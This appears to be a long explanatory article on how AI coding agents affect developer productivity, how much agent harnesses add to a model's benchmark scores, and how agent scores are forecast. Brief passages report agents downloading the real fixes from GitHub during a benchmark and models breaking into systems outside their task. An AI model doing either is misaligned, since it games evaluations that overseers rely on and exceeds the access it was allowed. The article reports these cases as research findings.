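A merged pull request is still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from the first line of code to the release, the packaged version that users can install. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool.

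Demirer and colleagues' main difficulty was finding a comparison group, because by 2025 a developer with no recorded AI use might well have been using a tool privately. They matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had similar activity over the previous 12 weeks. The comparison developer also had to be active on the matching date. Otherwise any tool would appear to increase activity, because people tend to install tools on days when they are working.

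Demirer and colleagues found that the two groups' activity followed the same path before adoption. They also applied the method to coding tools without AI, to see whether adopting any new tool came with a rise in activity. The effects of AI also tracked the dates of major model launches. Still, someone who adopts an agent because a big project starts next week would have written more code even without it, and such plans don't show up in past activity.

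The study separates three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code on the developer's own machine; and, most recently, agents that work on a task independently and return a pull request. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding independent agents brought it to 180%. Each generation brought both newer models and different software around them, so these figures don't separate the effects of the two.

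With all three generations of tools, output at each stage came to these multiples of its earlier level:

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A large drop comes between pull requests and projects, where Demirer and colleagues assume that current agents stop contributing directly. An agent can open a pull request, but a person usually decides what to start and when to publish.

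Counting releases may understate the gain, though. If pull requests rise 2.5-fold and releases 1.3-fold, the average release contains almost twice as many changes as before. Some releases will therefore have more features or fewer bugs, which a count of releases doesn't measure.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this missing value among users, with monthly data on ratings or downloads from Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps have been released since mid-2025, with the sharpest increases on Apple's and Chrome's stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four, and a larger share of them never reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. The data can't distinguish these explanations, and they leave out software that companies write for themselves,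 where a small tool with ten users can be worth a lot.

### Why faster coding adds so little

If coding takes up a share *c* of the work and becomes *k* times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*k*)

A developer might spend 16 of 40 weekly hours writing code and the other 24 reviewing, planning, talking to colleagues and deciding what to build. If an agent makes coding five times faster, the coding takes 3.2 hours instead of 16. The same week's work then takes 27.2 hours, so the developer is 1.47 times as fast overall.

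Coding now takes only 12% of the developer's working time, so speeding it up further adds little. Coding ten times faster instead of five would raise the overall speedup to 1.56, and even if coding took no time, it would reach only 1.67. Cutting the other 24 hours by a quarter, with coding still five times faster than before, would raise it to 1.89. A stronger coding model can therefore score much higher on a benchmark while adding very little to a developer's output.

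The formula also assumes that faster coding leaves the other work unchanged. If more and longer code changes increased that work from 24 hours to 36, the week would total 39.2 hours and almost all of the gain would disappear. The company that He and colleagues studied avoided this partly by using software to review code.

A second assumption is that the developer can spend the saved hours on whatever is holding up the work. Often someone else does the reviewing, and that person has no more time than before. Demirer and colleagues model this case by keeping human effort at the later stages fixed. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A*, output at the next grows by

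[θ · *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more code, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. When σ is 0, extra code adds no output without more review, while above 1, abundant code can largely make up for scarce review. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With θ = 0.4 and *A* = 5, output grows by a factor of only 1.18, compared with 1.47 for the developer who can move hours around. Unlimited code would raise the factor to 1.19.

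Real companies are probably somewhere in between, since they can train more reviewers or move people between jobs, but only slowly. An agent that tested its own changes well enough to need less review would help more than one that wrote code faster. Outside the company, demand is the limit, because people have only so many hours for new apps, however cheap the apps are to make.

### Work that nobody would have done

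The bottleneck formula assumes a fixed list of tasks. But people do more of a task when it takes much less effort, and a measure of time saved can miss the benefit of that extra work.

HPかわさき, in *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開*, summarises Anthropic's August 2025 study of its own engineers and researchers. Participants said that 27% of the tasks Claude helped with would not have been done otherwise, including small improvements that had never been worth anyone's time. More of the benefit they described came from extra output than from hours saved.

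Suppose a dashboard would take 20 hours to build by hand but is worth only about ten hours of the developer's time, so nobody builds it. With an agent, it takes two hours, so it is now worth building, and the gain is about eight hours. Developers surveyed about how long the work would have taken without AI would report 18 hours saved, more than twice the actual gain. A trial whose tasks come from a to-do list written before anyone had an agent would record no gain, because the dashboard was never on the list.

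So measures of time can err in either direction, and it matters who picks the tasks. METR's first trial used tasks the developers had already planned, which probably excluded much of this new work, some of which would be valuable. In the study by He and colleagues, managers had the largest proportional gain, at 86%, presumably because they could now write code they had previously lacked the time for.

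This argument is strong enough that the bottleneck result can't be treated as an upper limit on agents' value. Someone whose new projects are 80% coding gets a 2.8-fold speed-up on them from the same agent. App stores are the best place so far to check whether such new work finds users, and the early evidence there is poor. Nobody has comparable data for internal tools and research code.

### Twelve times as productive?

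METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR suspects that even the value figures are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Another of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR would call that more output, not more valuable output.

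Anthropic's staff report the largest gains. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives their median estimate as a twofold gain from Claude Opus 4.6 and their average estimate as a fourfold gain from Mythos. The Indian Express reports that by October 2026, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

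The newest number, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the chat system Anthropic uses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had made similar objections to an earlier Anthropic survey in May, criticising its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

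Correcting the twelvefold figure for the self-report error found in METR's 2025 trial gives very different results depending on the method. Developers in that trial believed AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been without AI, but it had actually risen to 119%. Someone who claims to be 12 times as fast claims to need 8% of the time. Adding the same 39 percentage points gives 47%, or a 2.1-fold speed-up. Dividing the twelvefold figure by the ratio of 119 to 80 gives an eightfold speed-up. The trial measured the error in a handful of developers using much weaker tools, so it isn't enough to show which result is closer.

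METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, which could be consistent with the staff's answers. By the bottleneck formula, a twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work would double the overall speed if AI didn't accelerate the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to run. Many people probably think of the tasks they give to an agent when they answer a poll like this.

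Anthropic's code output can be counted rather than guessed at, and the company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, each researcher's effective output more than doubled under all the standard economic models considered. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. It is also doubtful that the code is as concise as before, because lines of code grew far faster than commits among the GitHub developers. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that Mythos raised labour productivity about 1.6-fold, compared with the fourfold gain that staff reported.

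METR recommends that AI companies ask managers about the value their teams produce, since managers already have to decide what AI is worth paying for. It would also like to ask workers how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then take it away from some of them.

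## One model in different harnesses: how much the surrounding software adds

A company that wants more from its agents can wait for a better model or improve the harness around the one it already uses. The field studies of developers can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, because each new generation of tools changed both at once. Other researchers have given one model the same tasks in several harnesses. The model's scores in well-made harnesses are usually within a few points of each other. A few comparisons have found gaps of 30 points or more, most of which have an identifiable cause.

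### Gains expressed as training compute

Researchers suspected early on that scores understated what existing models could do. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as giving it a web browser, showing it solved examples or running it as an agent. A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner called such gains "unhobbling" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected them to turn chatbots into agents that could replace remote workers.

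A five-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a five-point gain on a programming test, so Davidson and colleagues converted both into training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = *C*′ / *C*

where *C* is the training compute of a model, and *C*′ is the compute that a model without the technique would need to match the first model's score with it. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5, and adapting the model to use them typically cost less than 1% of its original training compute.

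One of their examples is LATS, an agent that tries several lines of action, tests the code it has written and returns to the most promising attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 prompted with a few solved examples. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But GPT-3.5 used about 80 times as much compute per problem with LATS as without it.

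A larger model also costs more to run, but much less than a small model in LATS. If a developer splits ten times the training compute evenly between a larger network and more data, the network becomes about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten) and about 3.2 times as expensive per token. On that assumption, the small model in LATS costs roughly 25 times as much per problem as the large model. The extra cost may be worth paying for a few hard problems, but not for millions of routine ones.

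These gains don't carry over directly to current agents. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many agent systems, because a model without tools can't do the tasks, however much compute is used to train it. Several of their techniques changed the model's weights, so those gains didn't come from the harness. Developers have since trained some of the techniques, such as reasoning step by step, into their models.

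### Similar pass rates in ready-made harnesses

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. They used nearly the same system prompt throughout and limited every attempt to 15 minutes.

| Harness | Solved by Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved by MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
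|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

With the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by at most 8 percentage points, and the confidence interval for the largest gap included zero. Tokens used per solved task, including those spent on failures, differed about 40-fold.

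The 40-fold difference in token use is probably overstated. Qwen in Goose used about 13,000 tokens per attempt over an average of 18 turns, or roughly 750 tokens per turn. That is hardly enough for the task and the tool descriptions, let alone the growing history that an agent normally resends to the model every turn. Goose reports only a total, which probably leaves out most of this repeated input. Vats and Golev mention the difference in accounting but consider the ratio robust. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode report tokens the same way, and their token use differs by a factor of only 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax.

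The harnesses also failed in different ways. In OpenHands-SDK, the agents finished with a plausible but wrong solution on 6 of the 50 tasks with Qwen and 8 with MiniMax. Vats and Golev found no such failures in the other two harnesses. Goose mostly stopped when it was stuck, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A developer has to check OpenHands-SDK's results more carefully than OpenCode's, even though the two had identical pass rates.

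### Harness swaps compared with reruns

An agent's score usually varies from run to run, so a gap between two harnesses could be due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) cite an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the same agent.

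Seven models, from the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5, were each tested in three harnesses as their makers ship them. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading and editing files, lengthy standing instructions and automatic summaries of older material. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified in all three harnesses, and four of them also attempted 447 easier tasks.

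On the hard tasks, changing the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as a rerun. Changing the model changed 26%. The agents also edited nearly the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun. On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models, so any gain in pass rate from a year or two of product engineering should have appeared in this comparison. The release used also made little difference for an older model, Claude Opus 5, which came within one task of its usual result in a Claude Code release from a year earlier. Another study that Liu and Han cite ran one model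 in 35 consecutive releases of a harness and found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled.

Some pairings of model and harness did produce real differences. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way, of which 33 failed. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, solving 27 in each of its two runs, compared with 21 and 20. Choosing a harness from the Qwen results would therefore have led to the wrong choice for DeepSeek.

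The benchmark may make harnesses look less important than they are. OpenAI's audit had found serious flaws in 82 of its 500 tasks. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved 458 of the 492 tasks it was tested on, so it must have passed at least 40 of the flawed ones. If it partly remembered the fixes, it needed little help from any harness to find them. Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet editing and could rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses, but they have no such test for the strongest models.

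### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that among leading models the choice of harness often matters more than the choice of model. Their main example is SWE-bench Pro, where six frontier models in one standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code.

On *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work, scores by contrast varied more across models than across harnesses. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built its more than 1,000 tasks, in 55 fields, from projects that over 250 experts had already completed. In one task, the agent has to rebuild an existing computer game in a particular design program, and a script compares the maps and characters with those in the original. Liu and Han report that scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same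 model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

Comparing those two ranges exaggerates how much the models varied relative to the harnesses, because twelve results usually have a wider range than five. If both groups varied equally and followed a normal distribution, the range of twelve would be about 1.4 times the range of five. The observed ratio is 3.4, so after adjusting for this, the models varied about two and a half times as much as the harnesses. Most combinations had only one run, so chance could account for a good part of the 4.9 points.

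The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the answer depends on which models are in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues propose splitting the variance of the scores into three parts:

Var(*B*) = variance between models + variance between harnesses + interaction

The first part uses each model's average over all harnesses, and the second uses each harness's average over all models. The interaction is whatever remains, such as OpenCode being good for one model and bad for another. Liu and Han don't report this split, but one can calculate it from their results on the 45 hard tasks:

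| Models included | Between models | Between harnesses | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 96% | under 1% | 4% |
| The four that average 19 to 24 solved tasks | 57% | 2% | 42% |

The choice of model explains nearly all the variation in performance when the models range from a small open model to Opus 5.5. Among four models of similar strength, the harness matters a good deal, but almost entirely because different harnesses suit different models. So Zhang and colleagues are right that a ranking of close competitors can change with the harness. The data don't support the idea that one harness is better for every model.

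### Where the large gaps come from

Several comparisons found much larger effects than Liu and Han did:

| Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, GAIA Level 2 | 56% | 84% | A basic loop, or separate planning, acting and reviewing with a search tool |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | A standard harness, or Claude Code |
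| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% | 68% | A general-purpose harness, or one made for coding |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | A neutral harness, or one with OpenAI's memory handling |

The GAIA result comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a controlled experiment with five models, three harnesses and three attempts per question. Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error code that the evaluation software couldn't read, which ended the attempt. This mostly affected the two more structured harnesses. The 28-point gap excludes those attempts, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. Neither figure is clearly right, because questions that required the agent to open many web pages may have been both harder and more likely to trigger the fault.

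The basic loop also had different tools, with a web browser in place of the two structured harnesses' search tool and text editor. The structured harnesses organise the work differently from each other, but in Starace's statistical model they improved Opus 4.7's odds of success by almost the same factor. Both have the search tool and a planning step, so the experiment can't show which of these features helped.

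ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The second harness used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's input. Memory made the difference, because a puzzle can take many moves and an agent that loses its notes on what a button does has to find out again. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models, but the 99.9% score is more informative for a customer who can use OpenAI's memory features.

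More aggressive memory handling can lower an agent's score. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested it on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from scratch by observing how the original behaves. Compressing the history cut input by 54% for Qwen3.7-Max and 77% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The summaries had probably dropped requirements that the agents needed later.

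Poor connections between a harness and a benchmark can produce the largest gaps. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so the low score is very weak evidence of the harness's quality. A similar mismatch may explain part of the range in *Harness-Bench* (2026), where, according to Liu and Han, the scores of six harnesses spanned 23.8 points with the same group of models.

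Internet access can also distort a comparison. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. A harness with a better search tool would have scored higher by finding that fix more often, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

A model may also have learned to work in one particular harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another, while the original models' scores varied far less. OpenAI may well have trained Astra with OpenAI's own memory features, which the neutral harness lacks. Opus 5.5 did equally well in three very different harnesses, so this kind of dependence isn't inevitable.

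The 9.5-point gap on SWE-bench Pro is the hardest to explain. It is larger than the spread that Liu and Han cite for reruns, but the two scores come from Morph's leaderboard, not from an experiment with matched conditions. The harness could account for the whole gap, or a larger budget could account for part of it.

### Stronger models and harder tasks

If better models need less help, the gains from a harness should shrink over time. Hu and colleagues found some support for this in the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The OpenHands harness scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet. The stronger model had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because OpenHands multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 for the older model and only 1.3 for the newer one.

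Their own experiment used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 points to 2.7 across five generations of Qwen models. Among DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle and only 0.6 points for the strongest. The decline across the Qwen models could easily be due to chance, because with 300 tasks each gap has a standard error of about 2 points if two harnesses disagree on 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's data.

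The pattern reversed on ProgramBench. OpenCode did not consistently help weaker models, but it raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9% to 51.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.1% to 52.5%. Claude Code did about as well as OpenCode with these two models.

To find out why, Hu and colleagues added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Tools for reading and editing files raised Qwen's score by 4.6 points and DeepSeek's by 3.5. Helper agents with a specific job, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised the scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Helpers with general roles like "code generation" lowered the scores. All the features together raised them by 7.4 and 6.2 points, which closed most of the gap with the commercial products.

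The effect is easiest to see in single tasks. When Qwen had to rebuild jq, a tool for processing data files, it tried 133 inputs on the original program in the simple harness and passed 25% of the tests. In the richer harness it tried 43 and passed 68%. On the calendar program calcurse, the agent instead tried too few inputs in the simple harness. It began writing code after only three and passed 62% of the tests, compared with 75% after 45 inputs in the richer harness. The added features were designed for this kind of task, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary programming work.

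Starace's results also depend on difficulty. After dropping the faulty attempts, the gap between the best and worst harness was:

| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

On the easier questions, the gap shrank steadily as the models got stronger. On the harder ones, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. GPT-5.5 had small gaps on both levels, 4 and 6 points, so this pattern doesn't hold for all strong models. The search tool may be part of the reason, because it used each company's own search service where one existed.

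Arithmetic explains some of this. Suppose a harness multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 on every task. A model that solves 5% of tasks without it would solve 7% with it, while one at 50% would rise to 60% and one at 95% to 97%. As models improve on a benchmark, the gain in percentage points will therefore grow until they solve about half the tasks, then shrink. Weak models may also be unable to follow a complicated procedure, as Hu and colleagues suggest.

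Both studies ran their models with reasoning turned off, although people normally use the strongest models with it on. A harness that makes a model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, and so look more useful than it is in practice. Liu and Han kept reasoning on for their main runs and found no gain from the harness for Opus 5.5 on hard tasks. When they turned reasoning off for one small model, its pass rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the other two harnesses, although with 45 tasks this could be partly chance.

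### What a fair comparison needs

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs. An evaluator can put every model in one published harness, or test every model in every harness. Using one harness takes fewer runs, but the ranking holds only for that harness and favours models that suit it. Testing every combination shows how models and harnesses interact, but the number of runs grows quickly. Starace's design, with five models, three harnesses and three attempts at 139 questions, called for 6,255 runs. A reasonable compromise is to test each model in a common harness and in the one its developer recommends, as ARC Prize did with Astra.

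Readers need to know more than the harness's name, because its version, prompts, tools and memory rules can change the result, as can limits on time, steps and response length. Liu and Han's OpenCode result with Qwen3.8-27B depended largely on a length limit. On the Remote Labor Index, the newer agents had a critic and much larger budgets as well as better models, so nobody can say how much each contributed. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) also asks evaluators to record changes that the harness makes during a run.

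That paper cites a case where the harness affected safety as well as success. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could be more than 100 times lower with a production harness and system prompt than in its research setup. A safety result from one harness may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would behave in another.

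Repeated runs matter most when the differences between harnesses are small. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Liu and Han's easier tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not statistically significant. Even with 445 tasks, one run per harness detects a true difference of 5 points only about four times in five. With 45 tasks, it would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time. A two-point gain that a vendor advertises from a single run is therefore very weak evidence of a real improvement.

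Evaluators should also report the cost per solved task, including the money spent on failed attempts. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode on the 45 hard tasks. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a harness with shorter instructions isn't always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and its history grew with each step. For Opus 5.5, the cost per attempt differed by less than 10% between the three harnesses.

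Using more tokens doesn't necessarily produce a better result. Vats and Golev cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% in one harness with 3.9 million input tokens and 52.1% in another with 256.9 million.

Cost per solved task is still not enough to decide which harness is worth using. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode. If the five extra successes weren't luck, they cost about 25 yuan (roughly $3.50) each. That is almost nine times the average cost of a solved task across both harnesses, but far less than an engineer would charge to fix the same bug.

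## Predicting agent scores from compute and general capability

A developer planning its next model knows roughly how much training compute it will have months before anyone can test an agent built on that model. Several groups have tried to predict how well such an agent will do from compute or from the model's results on simpler tests. If agents in a plain harness then do much better than a forecast that assumed such a harness, the model itself has probably become better at acting as an agent.

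### Many benchmarks, a few common factors

The traditional way to find a scaling law is to train a series of models that differ mainly in size and fit a curve to their results. Training these models is expensive, so *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) used about 100 existing models instead.

The models' benchmark scores can be arranged in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the others, so the columns contain much the same information. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Ruan and colleagues kept the first three sums as measures of general ability. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who built on this method, report that the first sum alone accounts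 for around 80% of the variance.

With only one sum, the method comes down to three equations:

*S* = *w*₁*B*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂ + …

*S* ≈ θ · log *C* + ν

*A* ≈ σ(β · *S* + α)

*B*₁, *B*₂ and so on are a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, and the *w* are the weights. *S* is the model's general ability, and *C* is its training compute. θ and ν are fitted separately for each family of models, meaning models of several sizes that one developer trained similarly. *A* is the score on the agent benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function that METR also uses for its time horizon. In these equations, ability rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by ten, and the agent's score follows ability along an S-shaped curve.

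Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of *S*, β is 1.5 and α is −3. As *S* goes from 0 to 4 in steps of one, the agent's score goes from 5% to 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. *S* rises steadily, but someone who looked only at the scores might think the ability had appeared suddenly in the middle. Ruan and colleagues reported that they could use simpler tests, which involve no agent, to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do on agent tasks.

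The second equation is less good at predicting the scores of future models, because θ and ν describe one model family. Pimpale and colleagues point out that a forecast based on one family leaves out improvements in training methods between families, so it underestimates the scores of later models.

### Six ways to make a forecast

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods in February 2025. Two go straight from an input *x* to the benchmark score *y*:

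*y* = σ(*a* · *x* + *b*)

The input is either the logarithm of training compute or simply the model's release date. The other four methods first predict a measure of general ability, *z*, with a straight line, and then convert it into a score:

*z* = *c* · *x* + *d*, then *y* = σ(*e* · *z* + *f*)

For *z*, they used either the first principal component or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. They fitted the straight line only to frontier models, those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten. They fitted the S-curve to all the models, assuming that ability translates into scores the same way for weak and strong models.

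They tested the methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard, sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, an average error that gives extra weight to large misses:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
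|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date predicted agent scores better than training compute did in both of the two-step routes. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date is a proxy for everything that improves over time, including algorithms. Their compute figures cover only pretraining and leave out later training and any reasoning at run time. Each group had few frontier models, so small differences, such as the one between 8.2 and 9.5, could easily be noise.

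The leaderboard's six benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, maths and the ability to follow instructions, and none of them involves an agent. The backtest shows that the method predicts scores on exam-like tests to within about ten points, which only indirectly supports using it on agents.

For their agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Chatbot Arena ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from those ratings. The principal component had done slightly better, but they used the ratings because nearly every frontier model has one, while developers no longer publish training compute for most of them. They ran 17 models in one simple harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages or two million tokens. They based the "low-elicitation" forecast on these results. For the "high-elicitation" forecast, they added the best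 published results, most of which came from harnesses built for the benchmark.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |

They attribute the smaller difference on Cybench to the fact that developers had put much less effort into building harnesses for it.

### A forecast of 54% and a result of 76.8%

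Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, just before the date of the forecast. In the plain mini-SWE-agent harness, it solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported 80.9% for the same model in its own setup, which was still the best published score in February 2026.

| | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Best agent | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
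| Difference between the two | 33 points | 4 points | |

The forecast for the best agent was about as accurate as the backtests suggested, but the forecast for the simple harness was off by more than twice the usual error. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a good harness to keep raising scores substantially, as it did in their data, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of tasks in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one, a gain of 29 points. A year later, a better harness added almost nothing to Opus 4.5's score.

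The most likely explanation is that developers trained into the model much of what elaborate harnesses used to supply. In 2024, a good SWE-bench harness included instructions to find the bug first, write a test for it and try again after a failure. Guo and colleagues call moving such behaviour into the weights "internalization". Chatbot Arena ratings would largely fail to reflect it, because people who compare chat answers don't see whether a model reruns its tests. A curve that predicts agent scores from those ratings would then give predictions that are too low for newer models. This explanation also fits Liu and Han's experiment, in which Opus 5.5 did equally well in three very different harnesses.

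Other changes could account for part of the error. Opus 4.5 can reason at length before it acts, and Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for this and might be too conservative. A harness with simple tools may also allow many steps. In Liu and Han's study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, far more than a 50-message limit would allow. And if Opus 4.5 had memorized some of the human fixes, it would have needed little help from any harness on those tasks.

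The benchmark's faults also make the two results look closer than they are. According to OpenAI's audit, an agent that had never seen the human fixes could score at most about 84%. If so, the 76.8% run failed about seven percentage points' worth of solvable tasks and the 80.9% run failed about three, so Anthropic's setup avoided more than half of the remaining failures. The same limit partly explains why the higher forecast, 87%, was too high. Pimpale and colleagues' curve assumed that a good enough agent could reach 100%, but even an agent that solved every task honestly probably couldn't have reached 87%.

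### What a pretraining budget allows

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score a developer can expect to reach with a given pretraining compute budget after the usual later training. They used about 5,000 existing model versions and evaluated more than 2,000 others themselves, nearly all of them with public weights.

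Two models with the same pretraining compute can differ a lot, because their developers trained them differently afterwards. An average would therefore describe typical work rather than good work. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate the score that only 2% of models with a given budget exceed:

*q*(*C*) = *y*₀ + *L* · σ(*a* + β · log₁₀ *C*)

The bottom of the curve is at *y*₀ and the top is at *y*₀ + *L*. The curve uses the 98th percentile instead of the maximum because a few outliers, such as models tuned to one benchmark, would otherwise determine its shape.

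At a budget of 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives these scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 70% | Yes |
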